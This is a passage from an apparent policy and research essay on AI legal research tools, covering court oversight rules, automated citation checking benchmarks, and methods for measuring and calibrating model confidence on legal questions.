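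Article 14 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. This definition covers more than following advice despite contrary evidence. The article singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as most judicial decision aids do.

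Awareness is a modest requirement, and a supplier might argue that a training session and a warning on the login page satisfy it, even if neither changes what judges do. Other articles require automatic logs, an appropriate level of accuracy, and instructions that state how accurate the system is. A court that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But none of these articles expressly requires a tool to abstain or to state its confidence in each answer.

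These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in courts (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Until then, a European court that wants logs or stated accuracy levels from a supplier should require them in the contract.

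Some existing and proposed American rules do address a machine's output. In Wisconsin, *State v. Loomis* requires written warnings with certain risk scores. In August 2025, a federal committee published a proposed evidence rule on machine-generated opinions that a party offers without an expert witness. Neither would govern how a research tool answers a lawyer.

### Whether a duty on the person is enough

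Many of these rules assume that errors will stay out of court if the person who signs a document has to check it. Courts have good reasons to put this duty on the signer. One identifiable person answers to the court, and the judge does not have to work out which version of which program produced a sentence. Judges already have power over the lawyers and parties before them, whereas a software company is usually not involved in the case. The duty still applies if a supplier withdraws a product, changes its model or refuses to explain how it works.

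Nicole Black, a lawyer and columnist, argues in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (2026) that even the new signature rules are redundant. She sees the problem as lawyers' competence, not technology, and thinks educating lawyers and enforcing the existing rules would be enough. Black works for a company that sells software to lawyers, but her argument has merit because Schwartz and Howe would both have avoided sanctions if they had read the cases they cited.

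The duty's weakness is that it gives no guidance on where to look. If a brief cites 40 authorities and each takes 15 minutes to check, the lawyer faces ten hours of work, possibly more than the AI saved, and has no reason to start with the citation that is wrong. As Demir argues, the lawyer still has to read every authority, but a tool can direct that reading to the answers most likely to be wrong, provided it doesn't present them all with equal confidence.

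Florida's rule and the Texas draft also apply to people without a lawyer, for whom the burden is heavier.

The Texas drafting group had expected fake citations to become less common as people learned about the risks. By May 2026, it had concluded that the decline "has not materialized", citing at least seven Texas appeals cases since February. The duty could still be having an effect, because AI use was growing and nobody knows how many fake citations lawyers caught before filing. The Administrative Office said in 2025 that it did not systematically track such incidents nationally, so the federal courts lacked a reliable count.

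Courts should therefore keep the duty on the person, since somebody has to answer for the filing. But courts and the firms that buy these tools could also require output that makes the duty practical to carry out.

### Output that would help people comply

A legal research tool could attach a record to each draft, with the following contents:

- For each authority, the record would give the database the tool searched, the date, and whether the citation led to a case with the stated name. It would also show whether the tool opened the full opinion or saw only a summary.
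- Beside each legal statement, it would print the passage the tool relied on and the outcome of the case. Each quotation would have a result showing whether those exact words appear in the source.
- Any failed check would have a specific label. Lexis plans such labels for fake citations that appear in court opinions, according to the UNC Law Library. They distinguish an invented citation, an invented case name attached to a real citation, an invented quotation and an invented holding. A drafting tool could apply the same labels before anyone files the document.
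- A search summary would list the queries, courts and dates covered, and state whether the tool checked for later rulings. A reader could then see that a search had left out, for example, the state's own appeals court.
- A separate column would show which authorities a person had opened, and when. The tool should leave the confirmation that someone has read and approved an authority for that person to complete.
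- In a judge's draft, the tool would mark each passage that makes a finding or exercises discretion, and each question on which it found no closely matching authority. The second mark would support the federal advice on novel questions.

The record should put unresolved items at the top, because a lawyer who sees 38 green ticks may not scroll down to the two failures. It should also stay attached when someone copies or forwards the draft. Ticks can encourage too much trust, so the record should define exactly what each one means, including that "citation found" does not mean the case supports the point.

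Such a record may contain confidential facts about a client. California's proposed comment on confidentiality would treat exposing client information to an AI system as revealing it if there is a substantial risk that someone could improperly access or use the information. So firms would need to control where the tool stores its logs and whether the supplier can use them for training.

Some litigants already have to produce part of this record by hand. In *In re Obeginski*, a Texas trial court ordered a self-represented litigant who had cited nonexistent cases to attach copies of every authority cited. An appeals court declined to overturn the order in March 2026. A tool that saved each opinion it opened could produce that attachment automatically, and any authority without a saved copy would be an obvious one to check first.

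## Checking that a cited authority exists and supports the claim

Anyone who wants to rely on a cited case needs to answer six questions, which the table lists roughly in order of difficulty. A database search is almost enough to answer the first two, but the last two require someone to read the case.

| Question | What a database lookup can settle | What needs reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does the citation lead to a case? | Nearly everything, if the database is complete for that series of reports | Nothing |
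| Is it the case the writer named? | Most of it, by comparing the names | Abbreviations and typing errors |
| Are the quoted words in the opinion? | Nearly everything, if the database has the full text | Whether the court was only repeating a party's argument |
| Is the page right? | The page of a quotation, if the text carries page numbers | The page itself, if the writer paraphrased |
| Does the case support the claim? | Almost nothing | The relevant passage, and enough around it to tell a holding from a dissent |
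| Is it still good law? | Whether an editor has recorded a later case against it | The later case, to see which point it affects |

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) is a Princeton study of automatic citation checking. It names five types of error that match the first five questions: non-existent citations, case name mismatches, verbatim misquotes, incorrect pincites and content misrepresentation.

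These checks are still necessary with newer models. Liu and colleagues gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting prompts, modelled on real filings that contained fake citations, and checked the more than 8,000 citations the models produced. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 versions led to no case or to a case with a different name. The figure fell to 1.23% for a GPT-4o version from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates leave out misquotations and misrepresented holdings, so the full error rates were higher. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, but a firm should still retest its tool after every model update, because the next version may make more of these errors.

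Models also can't reliably check citations from memory. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen (2026) asked 21 models to supply or complete citations without a database, and even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100.

### Looking up the citation and the name

CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has a tool that finds the citations in a block of text and returns a status code for each. The tool first standardises abbreviations, such as changing "US" to "U.S.", using a list the project built from over 50 million citations (Free Law Project, *Citation Lookup API*, 2024).

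According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup*, code 200 means the tool found the case, and 300 means the citation matches more than one. Code 400 means the reporter (the series of published opinions) is not in the system, as with the made-up "33 Umbrella 422". This is fairly good evidence of a mistake. Code 404 means the citation has a valid form but the tool could not find it in CourtListener, which may only reflect a gap in the collection.

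A citation may lead to a different case from the one it names. One of the ChatGPT versions cited *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, but the case at that location is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A program can catch this by comparing the cited name with the actual one, but too strict a comparison rejects good citations. LawSites' *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025) reports that, in a reviewer's test, a checker built on CourtListener caught the invented citations in a brief but also marked some real ones invalid because the brief had abbreviated the parties' names.

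People also mistype citations. The Princeton team's checker found more than ten such errors in briefs filed before chatbots were in use, including one that cited *Vela v. City of Houston* as 216 F.3d 659 instead of 276 F.3d 659. The Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* therefore suggests trying several kinds of search before concluding that an AI made a case up. A tool can do the same and show the user the likely correction.

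### Finding the quotation and the page

An ordinary text search of the opinion can check a quotation, as long as it allows for brackets, ellipses and line breaks. This check doesn't need a language model, and using one alone can make the result worse.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave fourteen model configurations a passage from a court opinion or brief and the text of the case or page it cited. Some of the citations were correct. In others, Verma had substituted a different case or changed only the page number. The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case. They caught only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and 52% to 83% in briefs.

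In one example, a passage quoted a rule that courts must analyse statements in context, and the altered citation led to a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something close to the rule. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses Verma examined included a similar invented justification. A lawyer who read only the explanation would probably find it convincing.

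When GPT-5 missed an incorrect page citation for a passage containing a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time, so a text search would have caught those errors. Verma instead tried stricter instructions, which raised GPT-5's catch rate on court opinions from 55.5% to 68.8% but also raised the share of correct citations it wrongly flagged from 11.6% to 16.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's false alarm rate tripled to 36.4%.

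Some of the altered pages may have supported the claim by chance, which would make the models look worse than they were. A wrong page number is also often harmless. Still, the experiment shows that a model can accept a citation because the page is on the right topic, without confirming that it supports the sentence.

Page numbers are also hard to obtain. Of the opinions the Princeton team's checkers retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. One brief quoted two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and cited "130 S. Ct. at 608–09". The lookup failed on page 608 but found the case at its first page, 599. GPT-5 confirmed both quotations and left the page unresolved because the free copy had no page markers. A tool should likewise report separately whether the case exists, whether the quotations are accurate, and whether the page is right.

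### Deciding whether the case supports the claim

Filings that courts have criticised often cite real cases that do not support the claim, and looking up the citation will not reveal the error. Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested whether models can detect it in *When Citations Mislead?*. Their benchmark, PARCEL, uses the short notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)".

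The study used a language model to write 3,396 such notes for 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. The decisions supported 849 of the notes and contradicted 1,698. The other 849 were plausible statements that the decisions neither supported nor contradicted. Seven models each received the full decision with one note at a time and had to label the note "supported", "refuted" or "not found".

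The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97% of the time, and six of the seven models reached at least 90%. Across all seven, the models wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that the decision contradicted and 15.4% of the claims that it did not address. The hardest unaddressed claims mentioned a relevant precedent that the decision never cited.

Missing support is harder to detect than contradiction because a single sentence can contradict a claim, while establishing that support is absent means ruling out the whole opinion. Models also fill gaps from general knowledge. Several accepted a note describing a conviction for "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident" when the decision gave only the statute's number. Counting this as an error seems harsh, since the description was accurate, but the same gap-filling would lead a checker to approve a correct statement of law even if the cited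 opinion contains nothing about it.

The 97% figure probably overstates accuracy on real briefs. The checker was given the right opinion and a single isolated claim, and the highest-scoring Gemini model seems to have also written the claims. Even at 97% accuracy, the checker would reach about one wrong verdict in a brief with 40 authorities.

Demir and Canbaz suggest combining models, since all seven were wrong on only eight claims. A majority vote would not have helped much, because at least four models were wrong on 158 claims (4.7%), more than the best single model got wrong. Disagreement between models may be more useful as a reason to send a citation to a person.

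### Running the first five checks together

A real checker has to find the citations, open the opinions and make all these decisions itself. The Princeton benchmark tests this with 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers put errors into half of them. The other 300 are older AI-written statements of what a case held, which the researchers checked by hand. They used 390 of the 1,300 for the test.

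GPT-5 could search CourtListener and the web, open opinions, and search within them. It kept notes on what it had confirmed. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8 with similar tools.

| Share of planted errors caught | GPT-5 with search | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 83.8% |
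| Verbatim misquote | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| All errors (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% |

Search raised GPT-5's recall from 58.2% to 84.4%. Liu and colleagues report that its precision with search, the share of its flags that pointed to a real error, was 40.8%. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was therefore only 55.0%.

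That calculation works only if they pooled all the errors, as opposed to scoring each excerpt and averaging. The percentages by error type fit 265 errors caught out of 314, which is 84.4%, so they did pool them. GPT-5 therefore raised about 650 flags to find 265 errors, and roughly six in ten flags were false alarms. (The abstract gives 82.8% recall and 60.5% F1, apparently from an earlier version of the test, in which GPT-5 caught only 18.2% of wrong pages. The page result is clearly unstable.)

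Claude Code was right in 76.1% of its flags but missed more than a third of the errors. A lawyer about to file might prefer GPT-5's results, since a false alarm takes a few minutes to check and a missed fake can bring a sanction. A law clerk screening every brief may not have time for GPT-5's false alarms. In carefully written briefs, a larger share of the flags would be false, because errors would be rarer than in the benchmark, where about a quarter of the citations contain a planted error.

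The perfect score on non-existent citations is less impressive because the researchers made them up using reporters that do not exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", whereas the fake *Varghese* citation in *Mata* used a real reporter and a plausible page. The misquotations were harder to catch than many real ones, because the researchers changed only a word or two.

Checking also takes a lot of work. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps, such as running a search or opening an opinion, per excerpt, although half the excerpts had no more than two citations. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, often after repeating a failed search, and running out of steps accounted for 36.7% of the errors it missed. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations. A tool that stops early should list the citations it didn't reach as unchecked, or the user will assume they passed.

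### "Not found" and "does not exist"

The test set included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources and left 33 unresolved.

Many of the missing citations are to unpublished opinions, which are real decisions that the court did not select for the printed reports. Lawyers often cite these by a Westlaw or Lexis number, such as 2006 WL 644442. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* points out that someone without Westlaw cannot tell which of an opponent's WL citations are fake, and so cannot report them to the court. Commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search, and the federal courts' own records system charges by the page.

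Free case-law collections can have large gaps. In *Validate Your Authority*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) tried to download the later case in each of 329 known pairs from CourtListener and obtained the text for only 239. In Canada, a free public database covers most court decisions, with generally complete coverage since 2001, so a failed search there is much stronger evidence that a case does not exist. One Canadian tribunal described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search".

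A tool that searches one incomplete database can't establish that an authority "does not exist". The checker that LawSites reviewed gave the same "invalid" label to real Westlaw-only citations and ones the reviewer had made up. A lawyer relying on that label could delete a good authority or wrongly accuse an opponent of fabrication. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of how training affects citations, handles this better by recording a legal citation that CourtListener cannot match as "unverifiable" instead of "fabricated".

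The tool should record which database it searched and whether it searched for the party names and docket number as well as the citation. For 2006 WL 644442, it might write "not found in CourtListener; Westlaw not searched". The tool can use stronger wording when it finds something that conflicts with the citation, as it would with *Varghese*, whose citation leads to a different case.

GPT-5 resolved the WL example by finding a federal court document that cited the same case, *Walters v. Benedict College*, under the same number. That is decent evidence that a 2006 case exists, but it would be weaker for a recent one, because fake citations have since appeared in court opinions. The matching citation also doesn't show what *Walters* held. A citation that can't be found should stay on the list of unresolved items until somebody produces a copy of the opinion.

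### Whether the case is still good law

A case can pass all five checks and still be useless because a later court overruled it. CourtListener does not record this. Lawyers check for it with a citator, a commercial service such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, whose editors label how later cases treated each earlier one. But Demir and Canbaz cite two comparisons in which citators missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments.

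*Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that about 7.8% of lower-court decisions are later reversed on appeal. Because of this risk, the tool it describes uses past briefs and internal guidance that includes alerts about overturned cases, rather than relying on a search of case law alone.

Language models are not yet a proven substitute for a citator. Demir and Canbaz gave four 2025 models the paragraphs in which a later case discussed an earlier one, and asked how the later case had treated it. The best model scored 79.1% on five broad labels. It found only 70% of the 30 examples with the most important label, which marks cases that a later court had invalidated.

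Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, asked a simpler question. They gave models the full text of Supreme Court opinions that expressly overruled an earlier case, and asked whether each opinion had overruled that case. GPT-5 correctly answered yes for 178 of 236 pairs, wrongly answered no for 55 and was unsure about three. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered yes for only 100, but it answered "unknown" for 131 and was wrong on just five. A lawyer using Gemini would have had more to read, but would have relied on far fewer overruled precedents. Because the right answer was always yes, the test cannot show how often a model would call a sound precedent overruled.

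A tool would probably give the model a citator's record as well as the text. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied what happens when such a record has gaps in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They used internet technical standards, which have a complete official list showing which documents replaced others. Four AI checkers reviewed answers that cited a replaced standard, and were given the titles, dates and summaries of both the old and new documents.

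Given the correct record, the checkers caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, no better than a simple lookup. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro had caught 23 of those 24 from the texts alone, but caught only one when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine. Changing the record's wording from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, made little difference.

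A warning that the record was incomplete brought Gemini back to 22 and GPT-5.5 to 23. The warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged eight of 48 standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced, up from none.

These results may not carry over exactly to case law. A new standard often repeats the title and summary of the old one, which makes a replacement easy to spot, while an overruling decision has different parties and may concern different facts. A legal checker might therefore do worse with the texts alone. But a gap in the record is a danger for any tool that passes "no negative history found" to a model as though it meant "good law". A developer could run the check with and without the citator's record and send a lawyer any citation for which the results differ.

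## Measuring how sure a model is of a legal answer

A text search can show that a quotation is missing from an opinion, but no search that simple can show whether a late filing is fatal to a claim. For questions like that, a tool needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Developers have three main ways to get one. Suppose a clerk asks about the late filing and the tool answers that it is fatal:

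| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The question, with a request for a confidence figure | A number the model writes, such as "85%" | Almost nothing beyond the answer |
| Repeated answers | The same question 20 times | The share of runs with the most common answer, such as 17 of 20 | 20 times the price of one answer |
| Option probabilities | The question and a fixed list, such as "fatal" and "not fatal" | A probability for each option, such as 0.85 and 0.15 | One call, often a cheap one, but somebody has to write the list |

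All three methods give 85% here, but the figure means something different in each case.

### Asking the model for a number

A language model states its confidence the way it writes any other text, by adding likely fragments one after another. This process doesn't ensure that the stated confidence matches how often the model is right, and it is usually too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The gap can be very large on unfamiliar material. On *MSQA* (2026), a test of questions rooted in different cultures, most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time even when they stated more than 90% confidence.

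A more accurate model doesn't necessarily give more reliable confidence scores. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) warns that reasoning step by step can make a model overconfident in its conclusion even when the logic is flawed.

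### Confident errors on Indian contract law

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, August 2026) is an audit of the confidence AI products state on legal questions. It gave 60 short scenarios to three products in the form ordinary users see: ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Meta AI inside WhatsApp, and the free version of Perplexity, which searches the web. Fifty covered established contract doctrine. The other ten concerned specific performance, a court order to carry out a contract, which a 2018 amendment changed from a discretionary remedy into the normal one.

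Each product received a prompt to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The high-confidence error rate is the number of wrong verdicts with a score of at least 9, divided by the total number of scenarios, 60.

| | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 53 | 46 | 41 |
| Wrong verdicts | 7 | 14 | 19 |
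| Wrong with a score of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| High-confidence error rate | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |
| Average confidence score | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |

Meta AI gave all its wrong verdicts a score of 9 or 10, so a user who checked only answers scored below 9 would have caught none of them. ChatGPT gave wrong verdicts with such high scores much less often, but mainly because it made fewer mistakes. When it was wrong, it gave a score of at least 9 more than half the time (four of seven), and Perplexity's share was similar (nine of 14).

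One scenario asked whether a buyer could hire someone else to complete a deal and recover the cost from the seller without giving written notice. The amended law requires at least 30 days' notice, but Perplexity made up a "7-day cure period". John and colleagues suspect that the many court decisions from before 2018 outweigh the newer statute in the models' output. The evidence for this is thin, because each product did worst on the ten amendment scenarios by only one answer compared with the ten on damages and contract terms.

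The prompt may also have raised the scores, as John and colleagues acknowledge, because it called for a definitive verdict from a senior jurist. Sixty scenarios are too few to rank the products precisely, since ChatGPT's and Perplexity's rates differ by only five answers. Still, the audit shows that people using these products in early 2026 could not treat a score of 9 out of 10 as a sign that an answer was safe.

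John and colleagues also surveyed a non-random convenience sample of 380 Indian law students. About 79% had come across a fake citation from an AI tool. Students who had seen several rated their own habit of checking citations at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for students who had seen none. John and colleagues suggest that bad experiences teach students to check, though they note that a one-time survey can't establish this. The cause could easily run the other way, because students who never check citations are unlikely to discover fake ones. Most students (81.6%) knew that filing invented cases could lead to contempt of court, but 71.1% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI.

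### Asking the same question many times

A developer can look at how often a model gives the same answer to a question, instead of trusting a confidence number the model writes. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tests this on 500 hard questions about which of two parties should win a case, built from US federal appeals in which one judge dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names because the models being tested had probably seen the original opinions in training.

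Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each of three models every question 20 times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each piece of text, to zero. A model's stability on a question is the share of the 20 calls in which it gave its most common answer. If it chose one party 14 times and the other six, its stability is 14/20, or 70%. With only two possible answers, stability can't fall below 50%.

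Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The researchers also tested o1, whose temperature users could not lower, and it was unstable on 14 of 50 questions. They could not establish why the other models' answers varied at temperature zero, but one possible cause is that cloud servers round numbers slightly differently or add them in a different order.

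A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The model had weighed the same arguments differently each time. A lawyer who asked once would have seen a competent argument for one side, with no sign that the next run might favour the other.

Stability was also a poor guide to what the court had decided. Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of the 500 questions, but its answers matched the court's only 53% of the time overall. Even if every match was on one of those 447 questions, at most about 59% of its unanimous answers matched. A mismatch isn't necessarily an error, because the judges themselves disagreed and the models saw only a summary. Still, getting the same answer 20 times out of 20 doesn't make it nearly certain who would win.

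These models date from 2024. The closest thing to a repeat on newer models is *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026). It used 15 split decisions, five from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's set and five each from England and Wales and from Ireland. Given the facts and the legal issue without any arguments, the 20 model configurations gave their most common answer in 71% to 97% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the top of that range, and GPT-5.1 reached 89% or 93%, depending on how much reasoning it did. The newer models still sometimes changed sides, but these percentages don't show how much stability has improved, because they count answers, whereas the 2025 figures count questions with at least one change.

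Suttle and Lillis then gave the models written arguments for both parties and reversed the order in which the parties appeared. The winner changed in 11% to 58% of trials. They conclude that order has a significant effect, but some of those changes would have happened without the reversal. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave its usual answer 92% of the time when the order stayed the same. At that rate, two runs can give different answers up to 15% of the time, and reversing the order changed the answer in only 11% of trials. The effect looks real for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose answer changed in 18% of trials, because chance would explain changes in at most about 6%. This comparison is rough, since the runs that measured consistency contained no arguments.

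A more basic limit of repetition is that a model can be consistently wrong. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, asked models whether a confidentiality agreement supported a statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. They sent Gemini 3.5 Flash each of 30 questions 12 times in identical requests. Its answers never changed, and five of the 30 were wrong.

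They also asked one question about each of 93 other contracts, 12 times per question, varying the order of the answer options and how much else the request contained. When all 12 answers agreed, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 92% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 89%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 86% and a decision model called Jev 80%. Some answers may have been marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key, which the researchers did not recheck. Taking a majority vote of three answers tripled the cost and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point, usually lowering it.

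Thirteen of Jev's 17 consistent errors were on statements that the contract did not mention. Jev repeatedly answered as if the contract had settled the point, and asking again could not fix these errors.

A developer who does use repetition should vary the wording and order between runs. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 29 of 30 questions consistently when the request was identical, but only 23 when it varied. *Not ready for the bench* (2025), a study of whether models can help interpret legal language, also found that their judgments shifted with subtle changes to the prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of AI graders, the majority verdict from about three runs matched the verdict from 50 runs 90% of the time. Reaching 95% took 11 runs, and the hardest questions needed more than 50. Each run is expensive if the model reasons at length.

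Another option is to ask several linked questions about one case and check that the answers are consistent. *Time as Structure* (2026) did this with legal deadlines, asking for the date of a claim, the deadline, the number of days late and whether the claim complied. GPT-5.4 contradicted itself on four of seven cases when it answered each question separately. Asking everything in one request removed the contradictions, but correct verdicts fell from five to four. Seven cases are too few to establish much about the model, but they illustrate how a tool can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

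### Reading the probabilities of fixed options

A decision model returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. In the late-filing example, it might return 0.85 for "fatal" and 0.15 for "not fatal". Some language models can supply similar figures, based on how likely each option's name is to come next in the text. But after a model has written three paragraphs arguing that the filing is fatal, it will give "fatal" a high probability even if the argument is weak.

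Decision models are cheap. Zhang and colleagues paid about a fiftieth as much to answer 17 questions about a contract with Jev as with Claude Sonnet 5, although Jev was right 77% of the time and Claude 82%. Decision models also usually make the same choice when a question is repeated. When *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) sent the same non-legal questions to five decision models twice, the models made the same choice both times in 96% to 100% of cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Jev's yes-or-no verdicts changed between runs only when its average probability was between 0.4 and 0.6.

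The probabilities cover only the listed options and add up to 1. If the correct answer is that the deadline doesn't apply at all, but that option isn't listed, the model will still divide the full probability between "fatal" and "not fatal". A high probability for the right option is also weak evidence that another model's explanation of it would be correct. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the best model scored 0.905 on closed questions, while no model scored above 0.451 for correctness in free text. The two scores use different scales, so the exact gap means little, but 45.2% of the legal provisions the models cited were the wrong ones.

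### Expected calibration error

Whichever method produces the figures, somebody has to compare them with correct answers before relying on them. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. In the notation of *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), slightly simplified:

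ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, accₖ is the share of answers in the bin that were right, and confₖ is the average confidence of all answers in the bin. The vertical bars mean that the gap between accₖ and confₖ counts as positive whichever is larger.

Suppose a research tool answers 20 questions about filing deadlines, all of which have settled answers:

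| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69% | 5 | 60% | 3 | 60% | 0.00 | 5/20 × 0.00 = 0.000 |
| 70–89% | 5 | 80% | 3 | 60% | 0.20 | 5/20 × 0.20 = 0.050 |
| 90–100% | 10 | 95% | 7 | 70% | 0.25 | 10/20 × 0.25 = 0.125 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.175, so the tool's confidence is off by 17.5 percentage points on average. In a pilot by Demir on questions about case holdings, two decision models had errors of 0.07 and 0.08, while a language model's stated confidence had an error of 0.29.

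The total doesn't show which errors are most dangerous. A lawyer would probably check the answers at 60% anyway, but might rely on the ten in the top bin, three of which are wrong. Under the Indian audit's definition, that is a high-confidence error rate of 3 in 20, or 15%. The sample is also so small that one more right answer in the top bin would have lowered the ECE to 0.125.

The ECE doesn't measure whether a tool gives right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, so this tool could have scored a perfect zero by attaching "65%", its overall accuracy, to every answer. The Brier score partly corrects for this. It is the average squared difference between the confidence in each answer and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. If each answer has its bin's average confidence, the tool above scores about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 it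 would get by attaching 50% to every answer.

Evaluators can also measure separation directly, as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence figures at random would give 0.5. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained more than ten kinds of program to predict whether a reasoning model's answer was right, and tested them on material that included over 21,000 legal questions. The best separation score was only 0.672. A different kind of program had the best ECE, 0.148, so a supplier that quotes only one of these figures may be leaving out the worse one.

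### When there is no settled answer to score against

These calculations assume that somebody knows which answers were right. That assumption is reasonable for the 30-day notice rule in the Indian statute, but many legal questions have no answer key.

When federal appeals courts disagree, for example on whether to enforce a type of lease clause, the correct answer depends on which court binds the judge, and in a circuit that has not ruled there may be no settled answer. The Indian audit included the unsettled question of whether the 2018 amendment applies to contracts made before it. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that it did not, but recalled that ruling in 2024. Meta AI treated the point as settled and gave its confidence as 10 out of 10. It should have said that the law was uncertain, although the prompt's demand for a definitive verdict made that less likely.

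An evaluator could still score a tool on such questions by asking something that has an answer, such as whether the courts disagree and which court took which side. Another option is to compare the tool's confidence with judges' votes. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* (2024) did this with models and votes from the European Court of Human Rights, and found limited alignment. But a 5–2 vote doesn't mean the winning side had a 71% chance of winning, since the same seven judges might vote the same way every time.

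Other questions have no answer until a court decides, such as whether a particular judge will find that a driver took reasonable care. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard cases have a right answer in principle, which can be found through proper interpretation. Others think that legal rules sometimes don't determine one. A tool doesn't need to resolve that debate, because on either view it can't look up the answer in advance.

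A model can forecast a case's outcome, though, and an evaluator can score the forecasts once enough cases have ended. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) used records from 102,721 US civil cases to predict whether each would end in a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. They trained their model on the earlier cases and tested it on the later ones, using only what was in the court record at the time of each forecast. The model was right 61% of the time overall, but 95% to 97% of the time when it gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability. Its confidence was therefore informative even though most outcomes were hard to predict.

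Details about the facts, the judge and the lawyers improved forecasts in predictable cases but added little in unpredictable ones. Some of the remaining uncertainty may come from things the parties knew that were not in the court record.

Past outcomes are also an imperfect standard for judging a model's answers. About a third of the cases in that sample settled, and nobody knows how a court would have decided them. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, point out that even when a court did rule, a higher court might have reversed the judgment if someone had appealed. When they trained models to predict rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, the predictions changed depending on how they treated judgments that had never reached its highest chamber. An evaluator should therefore say whether "right" means the first ruling, the final ruling or an expert's reading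 of the law.

### Doubt about the law and doubt about the search

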